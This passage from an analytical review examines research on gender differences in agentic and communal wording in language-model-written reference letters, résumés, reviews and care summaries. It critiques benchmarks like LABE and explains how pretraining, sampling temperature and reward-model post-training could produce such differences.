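Kaplan and colleagues based their predictions on reviews of letters in medicine and describe the human biases as reliably identified. The larger and later collections of human letters show small differences or none. Mao and colleagues studied letters for orthopaedic surgery and cite a review that found no significant gender bias in that field, but they still predicted that ChatGPT would show some because academic letters in general are known for it. A prediction based on their own field would have roughly matched their results.

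### Tests of newer models

In October 2025 Mao and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 their 30 pairs of prompts, with each pair describing a different relationship between an applicant and a referee. Agentic words made up 2.15 per cent of the letters for Eric and 2.11 per cent of those for Hannah. Communal words made up 0.88 and 0.86 per cent. The letters were about 300 words long, so each gap is roughly a tenth of a word. The study was small, but its results make a gap of more than about one word per letter unlikely on either word list.

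Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude from four results that ChatGPT's letters contain "nuanced and systematic" gender differences. Hannah's letters had more personal pronouns (10.5 per cent of words against 9.8), auxiliary verbs such as "can" (4.7 against 4.2) and words about communication (0.80 against 0.59). When both applicants were called Alex, the woman's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable" (3.3 against 2.8). None of the four results would remain significant after the correction Kaplan and colleagues used, so "systematic" is too strong.

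The prompts changed along with the model, so it is unclear whether newer models have lost the bias. Mao and colleagues described each applicant's situation, which left the model fewer details to fill in, and Kaplan and colleagues had found no agentic or communal difference for a research position even in 2023. Running the old prompts on a new model would better isolate the effect of the model.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write letters for Kelly and Joseph, varying their age (three ages) and occupation (eight occupations). For each of five word lists, they calculated an odds ratio that was above 1 if the wording followed the stereotype, and they averaged the five into a sexism score. Models that gave less sexist answers to a standard questionnaire on sexist attitudes did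 not write less stereotyped letters by this measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did well on the questionnaire but used many communal words in its letters for women.

The word lists make those letter scores hard to trust. The communal list includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Suppose the letters for Anna and Anton are identical except for names and pronouns, and each has 300 words. Both contain eight truly communal words, ten possessives ("her research", "his research") and two object pronouns ("I recommend her", "I recommend him"). The program would count 20 communal words for Anna and 10 for Anton, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. Even if the other four lists showed no difference, the average across all five would be about 1.2, so a model that treated the two alike would appear sexist. The program also counted any word that began with a listed term, so "star", on the standout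 list, would match "started". Errors like these could also hide a real link between the questionnaire and the letters.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports a smaller check in which a model wrote 400 essays from biographies of men and 400 from biographies of women. With a neutral prompt, agency scores averaged 0.610 for the men's essays and 0.591 for the women's, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

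In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models write recommendations of up to three sentences for 2,484 résumés. The female versions had a woman's name, title and pronouns, along with communal descriptions such as "empathetic" and "people manager". The male versions had descriptions such as "decisive" and "technical lead". Work history, education and skills were identical. The models used more warm adjectives and fewer agentic ones for the women, but the differences shrank sharply when the researchers ignored words that appeared in only one version of the résumé.

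For 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues also crossed the two kinds of cue, giving some candidates a man's name with the communal descriptions and others a woman's name with the agentic ones. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely changed the warmth or agency of the recommendation. Most of the difference depended on the descriptions. If a manager describes Anna as supportive and Anton as decisive, a model will probably repeat that, and a test that swaps only the names will miss it. The study is from November 2026, but its models include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of that year.

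The evidence on performance reviews is much thinner. In *ChatGPT writes performance feedback*, Textio, which sells writing software to employers, describes an informal test in which some prompts differed only in "his" and "her". Textio reports that ChatGPT's feedback followed the trends in workplace feedback Textio had collected, where men were more often called ambitious and women more often collaborative and helpful. This is weak evidence because it comes from a few prompts by a company with a product to sell, and it concerns an early version of ChatGPT.

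The closest recent test, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), compared the feedback that six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave on students' essays. It also measured how much the feedback varied when a model received the same essay twice with no change of gender. Overall, the models reacted less to explicit statements of gender than to implicit cues, so prompts that include a phrase like "a female student" may understate the problem. With male cues, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B wrote more abstract feedback with more academic vocabulary, which is a difference in register rather than in agentic or communal praise.

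There is even less evidence for languages other than English. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by models, but a résumé has less room than a letter for praise of someone's character.

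## Whether models exaggerate or reduce the human difference

Human referees might describe Anna and Anton just as differently as a model does. Suppose that referees who receive the same notes make 55 per cent of their sentences about Anton agentic and 52 per cent of those about Anna, a gap of 3 points. A gap of 3 points in the model's letters is inheritance, a wider gap is amplification, and a narrower one is reduction. A model with 75 per cent agentic sentences about Anton and 72 per cent about Anna also shows inheritance, because its style is more forceful than the referees' but the gap is still 3 points.

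These terms describe finished texts and not their causes. A model could match the referees' gap without having learned it from reference letters.

Researchers have often assumed that models inherit the difference found in human writing, without measuring whether they do. Kaplan and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both based their predictions on research into human letters, but neither group collected human letters for comparison.

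### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses human and model texts of the same kind, about comparable people, and measures them in the same way. A model's recommendation letters cannot be fairly compared with students' reviews of a professor, because students may complain about homework, which a referee would not mention. Using different word lists or classifiers for the human and model texts can also produce a gap in one set and miss it in the other.

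Comparable people are the hardest to find. Suppose human letters have a gap of 3 points, but 2 of those points exist because the men in the sample had led more projects. Only 1 point then comes from how referees treat gender. If a name-swap test finds a gap of 2 points in a model's letters, the model's response to gender alone is twice as large as the referees', even though the model seems to have reduced the human gap.

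The best design would give referees and a model the same notes, with Anna's name on half the copies and Anton's on the other half. In the psychology letters that Madera and colleagues studied, the gap in agentic adjectives was about 0.32 standard deviations. To have a good chance of detecting that a model had halved a gap of that size, the test would need about 1,200 letters in each of four groups (human letters for women, human letters for men, and the same two from the model). Exaggeration is easier to detect because the gap can grow far beyond 0.32 but can shrink only to zero before it reverses.

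### The LABE benchmark

The best-known claim that models amplify the human difference comes from Wan and Chang, who built the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE) to test GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It has 5,400 prompts, with 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. A typical prompt is for a letter about Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef. There are 40 names, five for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The prompts combine every name with 12 occupations and five ages for biographies and letters, and with 15 university departments for reviews. The prompts include no facts about what the person has done.

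Wan and Chang's classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. The table shows how much higher the average ratio gap was for men than for women. The difference between men and women in the share of agentic sentences is half as large.

| Kind of text | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 (human) | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 (human) | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
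| Reference letters | 4.6 (written by models) | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Wan and Chang conclude that models are more gender-biased than people because a model had the largest gender difference for every kind of text. But each time, they compared the highest of three models with a single human baseline. If all four had the same true difference and the measurements varied only by chance, a model would still have the largest measured difference three times in four. This would happen for all three kinds of text about 42 per cent of the time.

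The comparison for letters contains no human writing. Wan and Chang could not find a large public collection of human letters, so they used letters that Wan and colleagues had generated with a model from Wikipedia biographies in 2023. They argue that writing from a detailed biography resembles what a real referee does. That may be true, but the result still compares models given a biography with models given little more than a name and some labels. The difference was about half as large with the biography. Models may rely less on stereotypes when they have more facts, but the two sets of letters also differ in their occupations and in how openly the prompts state gender, which might also explain the result.

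**Biographies.** The baseline here really is human, and two of the three models showed a smaller gender difference than it did. Mistral's difference was larger by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, and it was slightly smaller than the human one when measured in odds. The odds that a sentence was agentic were 24.6 per cent higher for men than for women in Mistral's biographies, compared with 25.5 per cent in the human ones.

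The human biographies cover 28 professions, with 120 women and 120 men in each, but only comedians and fashion models are also among the 12 occupations in the prompts. The human difference varied greatly by profession, from 32 points in men's favour among pastors to 17 points in women's favour among painters. Nobody matched the women and men within a profession by achievement. The biographies are therefore poor evidence that models either reduce or amplify the difference.

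In professor reviews, all three models showed a much larger difference than the students who wrote on RateMyProfessors. This is the best evidence in LABE that models amplify the human difference, but the human figure is uncertain because it is based on only 447 reviews of women, compared with 2,069 of men. If the share of agentic sentences varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the human difference of 1.9 points has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Only GPT-3.5's result would fall inside that range.

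The mix of departments also affects the baseline. LABE's prompts weight departments equally, but the human average gives more weight to departments with more reviews. Weighting departments equally doubles the human difference to 3.8 points. Most of that comes from accounting, which had 20 reviews of women and a difference of 44 points in men's favour. Without accounting, the overall difference falls to about 1 point.

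The human and model reviews also seem to be different kinds of text. The classifier labelled about 78 per cent of the sentences in students' reviews as agentic, but only 33 to 44 per cent of those in the models' reviews. This difference is much larger than any difference by gender. Students were presumably writing about lectures and exams, while the models, with no experience of the professor, may have written general praise for being caring and supportive. A model that writes mostly about warmth may have more opportunities to vary that praise by gender than a student writing about an exam.

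The evidence supports a narrower claim, that these models consistently described men in more agentic terms than women when they had no facts to work from. Men had the higher ratio gap in all 36 combinations of model, kind of text and racial group, with differences from 2.4 to 22.2 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain that pattern. A classifier that tended to label sentences with "she" as communal could produce it, but the same classifier found only a small difference in the students' reviews, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. The models probably did show a larger gender difference than students in professor reviews, but the comparison with people remains untested for letters.

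### Race and gender together

LABE also varied race, unlike the letter audits by Wan and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues. The table shows the average ratio gap in letters for each group. A positive number means the letters had more agentic than communal sentences.

| Group in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19.8 | 9.1 | 25.8 |
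| White women | 10.2 | −2.9 | 16.6 |
| Black men | 13.5 | −0.8 | 13.0 |
| Black women | 4.7 | −5.3 | 5.5 |
| Hispanic men | 15.3 | 8.7 | 21.1 |
| Hispanic women | 6.0 | −7.3 | 7.7 |
| Asian men | 14.9 | 7.9 | 21.5 |
| Asian women | 5.2 | −3.0 | 13.9 |

Black women had the lowest ratio gap in five of the nine combinations of model and kind of text, and Hispanic women had the lowest in the other four. In Llama 3's letters, 63 per cent of the sentences about White men were agentic, compared with 53 per cent of those about Black women. The largest racial difference was in Llama 3's reviews of professors, where the ratio gap was 20 points lower for Black professors than for White ones. The model's difference by gender was 11.5 points.

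Texts about White people were not always the most agentic. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 wrote slightly more agentic biographies of Asian people than of White people, and GPT-3.5's reviews of White professors were less agentic than its reviews of Asian and Hispanic professors.

Wan and Chang stress that the models' bias is most severe where race and gender combine. In GPT-3.5's letters, White men were 9.5 points ahead of White women, 6.3 points ahead of Black men, and 15.1 points ahead of Black women. The last difference is slightly less than the sum of the first two (15.8), so GPT-3.5 did not seem to add a further penalty for being both Black and a woman. Other results did suggest a further penalty. In letters by Mistral and Llama 3, White men were ahead of Hispanic women by about 4 points more than the sum of the separate differences. In Llama 3's reviews of professors, White men were 29 points ahead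 of Black women, which was also more than the sum of the separate differences.

None of this shows that models amplify racial differences, because Wan and Chang found no open collection of human texts that recorded race. Hirtle and Kovner found that economists' letters were weaker for Asian candidates, but they measured length, superlatives and top recommendations instead of agentic wording. The prompts are also unusual because they state the person's race. Few managers would introduce an employee as "a Black female chef", and a description like that may lead a model to write about identity and community, which a classifier could label communal.

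### One matched comparison

*Contaminated Collaboration* came closer to a fair test. Students and Llama 3.3 70B wrote career plans from the same four invented biographies, with only the names and pronouns changed, and Wan and Chang's classifier scored both sets. The agency score was 0.117 higher for men in 40 essays by students working without AI, and 0.019 higher for men in the model's 800 essays. These differences correspond to ratio gaps of 23.4 and 3.8 points.

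The apparent reduction is large but uncertain. The students' figure comes from 20 essays for each gender, so the margin of error on the difference between students and model is about 0.11, slightly more than the difference itself. The researchers also told the model, but not the students, to avoid bias and to suggest careers based only on experience, skills and interests. Such instructions do not reliably reduce differences, and a similar one in LABE sometimes increased them, but the model's essays still don't show how it writes without one.

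The researchers treated the 3.8-point difference as compatible with chance even with 800 essays, which makes it a useful comparison for LABE's smaller results. Wan and Chang report differences of similar size as bias without testing whether chance could explain them. These include 3.4 points between Black men and Black women in GPT-3.5's biographies and 4.4 points in Mistral's letters. The consistency across LABE's 36 combinations is more convincing than any one of these figures.

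### Newer models and other kinds of text

Mao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-5 may be more neutral than human referees in one respect. They cite a study of orthopaedic surgery letters in which male referees' letters for men scored higher on "authenticity", LIWC's measure of spontaneous, unguarded language. ChatGPT-5's letters showed no significant difference, but the averages differed in the same direction, with 14.6 for Eric and 12.2 for Hannah. When both applicants were called Alex, the scores were 19.2 for the man and 16.1 for the woman. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation or less, too small for a study of 30 pairs to detect reliably.

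Their counts of agentic words also cannot show whether the model exaggerates or reduces the human difference. The margin of error on the difference between Eric's and Hannah's letters is about 0.27 per cent of the text, while the human gap in the older psychology letters was about 0.1 per cent. ChatGPT-5's result is therefore compatible with no gap, a gap as small as the human one, or a moderately larger one.

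Gender can still affect how recent models write in other tasks. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to write persuasive messages. They made each request twice, changing only whether the recipient was described as a man or a woman. The models tended to write more communal and affectionate messages to women and more direct and agentic ones to men. For example, Llama 3.3 urged a brother to learn a language because it would help his career, and urged a sister to learn one because they would spend time together.

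Pauli and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the messages, so a stereotype in the judge could have influenced the result. They checked this for Llama 3.3 by replacing gendered words with neutral ones, which barely changed the pattern of scores. Human readers saw the same difference. Across the 19 features the study scored, GPT-5 had a larger total difference than GPT-4.1, so newer models do not always treat women and men more alike. However, the study tested how models adapt messages to their readers, not how they assess people, and it included no messages by human writers.

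The German study *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* used prompts with far more information than LABE's. Its researchers combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching service with 40 German or Turkish names. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 then wrote a résumé for each combination. Using lists of German agentic and communal words, the researchers found no consistent difference by gender.

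The résumés did differ in other ways. The researchers removed names and neutralised gendered job titles, then trained a simple classifier to guess whether the original name was male or female. It was right for 82.5 per cent of GPT-4o mini's résumés and 87.7 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The most useful clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used the gendered "Fachmann", and Gemini used "Profi". All three words can describe the same skills, so the classifier mostly detected differences in word choice rather than in praise.

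One result for Qwen 3 8B fit the stereotype, with "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) more typical of men's résumés, but the overall counts of agentic words showed no consistent pattern. The classifier could hardly distinguish German from Turkish names, whereas LABE found racial differences. This contrast could come from the fuller profiles, the language, the models, or the use of names without an explicit label. The study did not include human-written résumés based on the same profiles, so it cannot show whether the models reduced a human difference or there was none to reduce.

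### Summaries of care records

Summarising a record gives a model even less reason to invent qualities, since the record contains all the information required. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested four models on London social workers' descriptions of 617 older people. Rickman first used Llama 3 8B to correct the spelling and produce a second version of each text with the gender changed, then kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same sentence lengths, ignoring gendered words. Each model summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

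In Rickman's study, Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words. Wan and Chang ranked the same model as the most biased of the three they tested, mainly because of its professor reviews. The results may differ because Llama 3 had a full description to work from in Rickman's study, though it had also prepared those texts, which might have made its summaries more alike. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia content.

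Google's Gemma 7B, by contrast, used 5 per cent more words about physical health in its summaries for men than in those for women, and 8 per cent more about mental health. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, typically in phrases such as "complex medical history". In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Gemma also tended to begin women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and men's by describing the person.

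These differences came from what Gemma left out. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a condition missing from the original. By contrast, a model writing a reference letter from a bare prompt must invent the person's qualities.

The summaries are not a measure of agentic and communal praise. Gemma more often described women than men as managing well "despite" their difficulties. In a reference, that would be a compliment, but a care manager who read it in a care record might conclude that the woman needed less help.

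Rickman did not compare the models with human staff, so Gemma may have been better or worse than a social worker writing the same summary. The source text still provides a useful baseline. Both versions of each record contained the same information, so any consistent difference between their summaries came from the model. The size of that difference varied by model, which a single figure for bias in language models would hide. Llama 3 added no difference that Rickman could detect, the older models BART and T5 added some, and Gemma added more.

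### Developers' own tests

The studies of letters, résumés and care records all came from outside the companies that make the models. Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. The bias chapter of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 contains one test, the "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", which the GPT-5.5 card also lists.

OpenAI uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot. A typical question is whether a user called Anna gets worse answers than a user called Anton. Whether a model uses different words to describe Anna and Anton when somebody else requests their references is a separate question. A manager who requests both letters is the same user each time, so a test that changed only the user's identity would not reveal a difference between the letters.

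## How training could produce the difference

If a model calls Anna supportive and Anton decisive when their notes are identical, the likely causes are its pretraining text, the link between gender and occupation in that text, the way the program selects each word, post-training, and published advice on writing references. Several could operate at once.

Researchers can test these explanations by looking for correlations, such as a pattern that appears in both online text and a model's output. They can also change one part of the training process and compare the results. Such interventions give better evidence of a cause, but most so far have measured something other than agentic and communal praise.

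### Pretraining text

Most real references are confidential, so a model presumably learns to praise people from biographies, news profiles, reviews, fiction and sample letters. If writers call women warm more often than they call men warm, a model that predicts their text accurately will give "warm" a higher probability after a woman's name. The difference should then appear in a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, and changing the pretraining text should change the difference.

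Evidence is mixed on whether human-written text describes women and men differently. Wan and Chang cite research from 2016 that found negative linguistic biases in Wikipedia's pages about women, and the biographies they scored described men in more agentic terms than women. Student reviews of professors showed only a small difference. *Out of the Lab and Into the World* (Benson-Greenwald, Joshi and Diekman, 2022) examined profiles of scientists published from 2011 to 2019, 27 in *The New York Times* and 97 in *The Scientist*, a magazine for life scientists. Agentic words were more common than communal ones, but profiles of women and men had similar shares of each.

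These samples were too small to rule out a modest difference. The larger one, with 39 women and 58 men, was likely to detect a gap only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the gap in agentic adjectives in the older psychology letters. Benson-Greenwald and colleagues also cite earlier research in which media coverage dwelt on women scientists' appearance and family roles. None of these studies examined sample letters, which are the closest in form to what a user asks for.

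Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared a model with its pretraining text. They chose OLMo 7B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had released both. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. When the base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", its mentions of women and men followed the same pattern, though women were slightly rarer than in the pretraining text.

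A base model is trained only on its pretraining text, so this pattern almost certainly began there. But the study measured who appears in each occupation, and a model could mention few women engineers yet praise them the same way it praises men.

A model can also repeat a distortion that exists online but not in the workforce. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Across 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "director of research", GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, tended to link the categories it associated more strongly with men to older people (a correlation of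 0.87). Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under women's and men's names. For the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and age helped men more than women. Anyone who based letters on such résumés would have less experience to praise in Anna than in Anton. Because the researchers chose the names, the experiment shows that ChatGPT responded to gender. The link between online media and ChatGPT is only a correlation, however, and the researchers leave the causal mechanism to future research.

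Another way to look for a stereotype is an embedding association test, which examines the numbers a model uses to represent text. An embedding is a list of numbers for a word or passage, and texts with related meanings tend to have lists that point in similar directions. The cosine measures this similarity, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. The test compares a passage's similarity to male words, such as "he" and "son", with its similarity to female words, such as "she" and "daughter":

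s = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words

The effect size, d, is again the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Here the averages are the mean s scores of the agentic texts and of the communal texts, and the standard deviation is calculated from the scores of both sets together.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) applied the test to 20 agentic and 20 communal job advertisements, using two embedding models. The agentic advertisements were closer to the male words in every comparison, with d between 1.01 and 1.45. These values are large, because this version of d cannot exceed 2 when the two sets are equal in size.

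But the agentic advertisements were for jobs such as regional director, and the communal ones were for jobs such as patient care coordinator, so the test may have detected a link between men and directing rather than between men and agentic words. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also call the test indirect evidence, because the embedding models were not the chat models whose behaviour they studied.

### Occupation as a stand-in for gender

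A model could favour communal words for women without linking the two directly. Suppose writers call nurses caring and engineers inventive whatever their gender, but most of the nurses they write about are women. A model given only the name Anna may describe her with the words it learned for nurses. If this is the cause, wording should depend more on occupation than on gender, and the difference between descriptions of Anna and Anton should disappear once the prompt says both are engineers. Eagly and Steffen found something similar in people, who saw women as agentic once they knew the women were employed.

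The first prediction has some support. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3, a newer model from the Allen Institute, write 9,600 stories about women and men in 15 occupations. A classifier scored each story for "regard", or how favourably it presents a person socially. Stories about teachers scored 2.15 standard deviations higher than stories about mechanics. In the base model, stories about women scored only 0.20 higher than stories about men. Regard is not the same as warmth or agency, so the comparison is only suggestive.

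The second prediction fails, at least for older models. The women and men in Wan and Chang's letter prompts had the same occupations, but the models still described the men in more agentic terms, so occupation cannot explain the whole difference. Seniority might explain more of it, since a model may assume that Anna has a more junior post than Anton in the same occupation, as ChatGPT did in the résumés. A tester could check this by adding each person's years of experience and responsibilities to the prompt.

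### How the program picks each word

A setting called temperature controls how closely a program follows the model's probabilities when it picks the next word. At a temperature of 1 it follows them exactly, and at lower temperatures it picks the more likely words even more often. The program raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the next word in Anna's letter must be either "warm", with a probability of 0.55, or "driven", with 0.45. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the probability of "warm" becomes:

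0.55² ÷ (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.3025 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 0.60

The probability of "driven" falls to 0.40. If the program always picks the more likely word, the probabilities become 1 and 0, and every letter for Anna contains "warm". The table also includes Anton, whose probabilities are the reverse of hers.

| How the program picks | Anna's letters with "warm" | Anton's letters with "warm" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
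| Temperature 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Always the likelier word | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

A slight difference in the data can thus become a consistent difference in the output. It can also disappear. If "warm" has a probability of 0.60 for Anna and 0.55 for Anton, a program that always picks the most probable word will call both of them warm. Temperature can only magnify or hide a difference that the model already has.

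The effect on a single word is small at ordinary settings. At a temperature of 0.7, the default that Guilbeault and colleagues used for ChatGPT, a probability of 0.55 rises only to 0.57. But the effect may build up over a letter, because each word affects the probabilities of those that follow. For example, after the letter describes Anna as "warm", the word "generous" becomes more likely.

Two groups of researchers have varied the temperature, but they measured the gender of the people a model wrote about, not the praise. Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for stories about people whose gender the prompt did not state. Their regression implies that the odds of a female character were about 2.5 times as high at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1.0, which fits the mechanism if the model already leaned towards women. Thaler and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which should turn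 a 70–30 split into about 77–23 in a simple choice between "he" and "she". They found little difference in the base version of OLMo 7B, although the settings mattered more in the post-trained versions.

### Post-training

Developers often post-train a model with the help of a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers raters would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that it gives answers with higher rewards. Raters may like a warm, enthusiastic letter whoever it is about. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a standard formula for the result that such training approximates. For a choice between two words, it implies:

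new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose "warm" starts with a probability of 0.55 for Anna and 0.45 for Anton, and the reward multiplies the odds of "warm" over "driven" by 9 for both. The probability rises to 0.92 for Anna and 0.88 for Anton. Post-training has narrowed the gap from 10 points to less than 4 without weakening the association behind it, because the odds ratio between Anna and Anton stays at about 1.5. A prompt that discourages warm words could widen the gap again.

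Fairness training could instead directly counteract the stereotype. If it overcorrected, a model would describe women in more agentic terms than men. Either way, the difference should change between the base model and the finished one.

In comparisons of models before and after post-training, averages usually change more than the ranking of groups. Thaler and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 7B mention women more often, but the stereotyped links between gender and occupation remained. According to *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), post-training generally raised the expertise in models' answers without much changing the ranking of demographic groups.

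Gadhia and colleagues followed OLMo 3 through three stages of post-training. When the prompt did not state the person's gender, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times those of the base model after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.1 times after training on tasks with checkable results. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, characters became more likely to be women than US workers in the same jobs, though carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. When the prompt stated the gender, regard fell after post-training, but less for women, so their small lead grew.

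Training seems to have pushed past the stereotype, but the example answers do not explain why. Female words were only 7.7 per cent more common in them than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may come from the prompts, which also changed in both this study and the earlier one by Thaler and colleagues. The base models had to continue an unfinished text, while the later versions received a question or an instruction. Among the three later versions of OLMo 3, which shared a prompt, the odds of a female character rose by only about a third, with wide margins of error.

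An older comparison has a similar weakness. *Bias of AI-generated content* credits human feedback with making ChatGPT's news articles less biased than those of GPT-3 davinci, an earlier OpenAI model. The balance of male and female words in ChatGPT's articles differed from that in matching human articles by 15.4 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for davinci. The margins of error overlap, and the two models probably differed in more than human feedback.

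Experiments on reward models provide firmer evidence. Christian and colleagues tested ten of them with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama models ranked agentic words such as "success" higher, while those built on Google's Gemma models ranked communal words such as "love" higher. The researchers then trained new reward models from both families on the same preference data. The gap narrowed during training, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that much data.

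The base model can therefore affect which style of language post-training rewards, even when the raters' preferences are the same. But the questions were not about women or men, and a reward model that prefers communal words might make letters about both equally warmer.

The strongest evidence that post-training can create a difference comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* by Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026). They first trained a small Qwen base model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person. The resulting model treated matched prompts about women and men, or about Black and white people, much alike. They then trained it to maximise the score of a reward model. Its answers became more helpful, but answers to matched prompts also came to differ more in substance, tone and assumptions about the person's capabilities, according to three language-model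 judges.

The reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. A bonus that was the same for every answer to a prompt would have had no effect on training, because the training method compares only answers to the same prompt. The harm comes when the person mentioned changes which answer scores highest. If a warm answer scores highest for a woman and a direct one for a man, each round of training will make the two answers less alike.

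To test this, Demir and colleagues trained other copies from the same starting point with altered rewards. In the most successful version, they swapped the gendered or racial words in the answers to score both sets under the same prompt, and penalised any gap between the average scores. The matched answers stayed more alike, though some difference developed. Since the copies began as the same model, the altered reward is the likely reason. However, the prompts were general requests, so the experiment does not show whether the same training would make letters for women more communal.

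Other reward models may behave differently. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a way to check, by adding "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of the same answer and comparing the scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared five leading reward models and found that their gender biases did not all run in the same direction, even though their training data partly overlapped. One was almost neutral on one test of gender bias but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. Two chatbots could therefore end up with opposite differences in wording even if their pretraining text was similar.

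### Advice to referees

Models have probably also learned from advice about gendered wording in reference letters. *Avoiding Gender Bias in Reference Writing*, by the University of Arizona's Commission on the Status of Women, warns that words such as "caring" and "helpful" are more common in letters for women and can hurt a candidate. It lists adjectives to avoid, such as "warm" and "conscientious", and adjectives to use, such as "confident" and "ambitious". The advice draws on the studies by Trix and Psenka and by Madera and colleagues.

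A model that learned to follow such advice would use fewer communal words in letters for women, or for everyone. But the advice also puts the word "women" close to "caring" and "warm", which could strengthen the association its writers want to weaken.

If models had learned the rule, the gender difference should be smaller in references than in other texts, because the advice is about references. In Wan and Chang's benchmark, the difference was about as large in letters as in biographies. Kaplan and colleagues found that ChatGPT used more agentic words for women with two of their prompts, but it also used more communal words for them, which the advice discourages. The nearly equal wording in ChatGPT-5's letters would fit the rule, but post-training or the more detailed prompts could explain it just as well, and all of this reasoning is inferred from finished letters.

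### An experiment to separate the causes

The best test would use a model such as OLMo, whose pretraining text and intermediate versions are public. Researchers could have the base model and each later version complete the same opening of a reference, given the same facts about Anna or Anton, to see when the difference appears. They could then change one part of the training process at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the gap shrinks |
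|---|---|
| Balance the pretraining text so that women and men are equally common in each occupation | Occupation standing in for gender |
| In the balanced text, also swap names and pronouns in a random half of the passages that praise someone | Gendered praise within occupations |
| Remove advice on writing references | An association strengthened by the advice |
| Use a reward model that ranks letters in the same order under either name | Post-training |
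| Raise the temperature to 1 | The way the program picks words |

Removing the advice might also widen the gap, which would suggest that the model had learned to follow it. Testing a new temperature takes little compute, but testing a change to the pretraining text requires training a model again, so researchers would probably start with small models.

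## Models that score candidates

A model can score Anna's finished CV or reference as well as draft a letter about her. It might score identical documents differently because one has Anna's name on it and the other Anton's. It might also give agentic words more credit in one person's letter than in the other's. Researchers have tested many times whether changing the name changes the score. The gaps are usually small, and in recent models they mostly favour women. There is very little evidence on whether models credit agentic words differently.

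### Scores for identical documents

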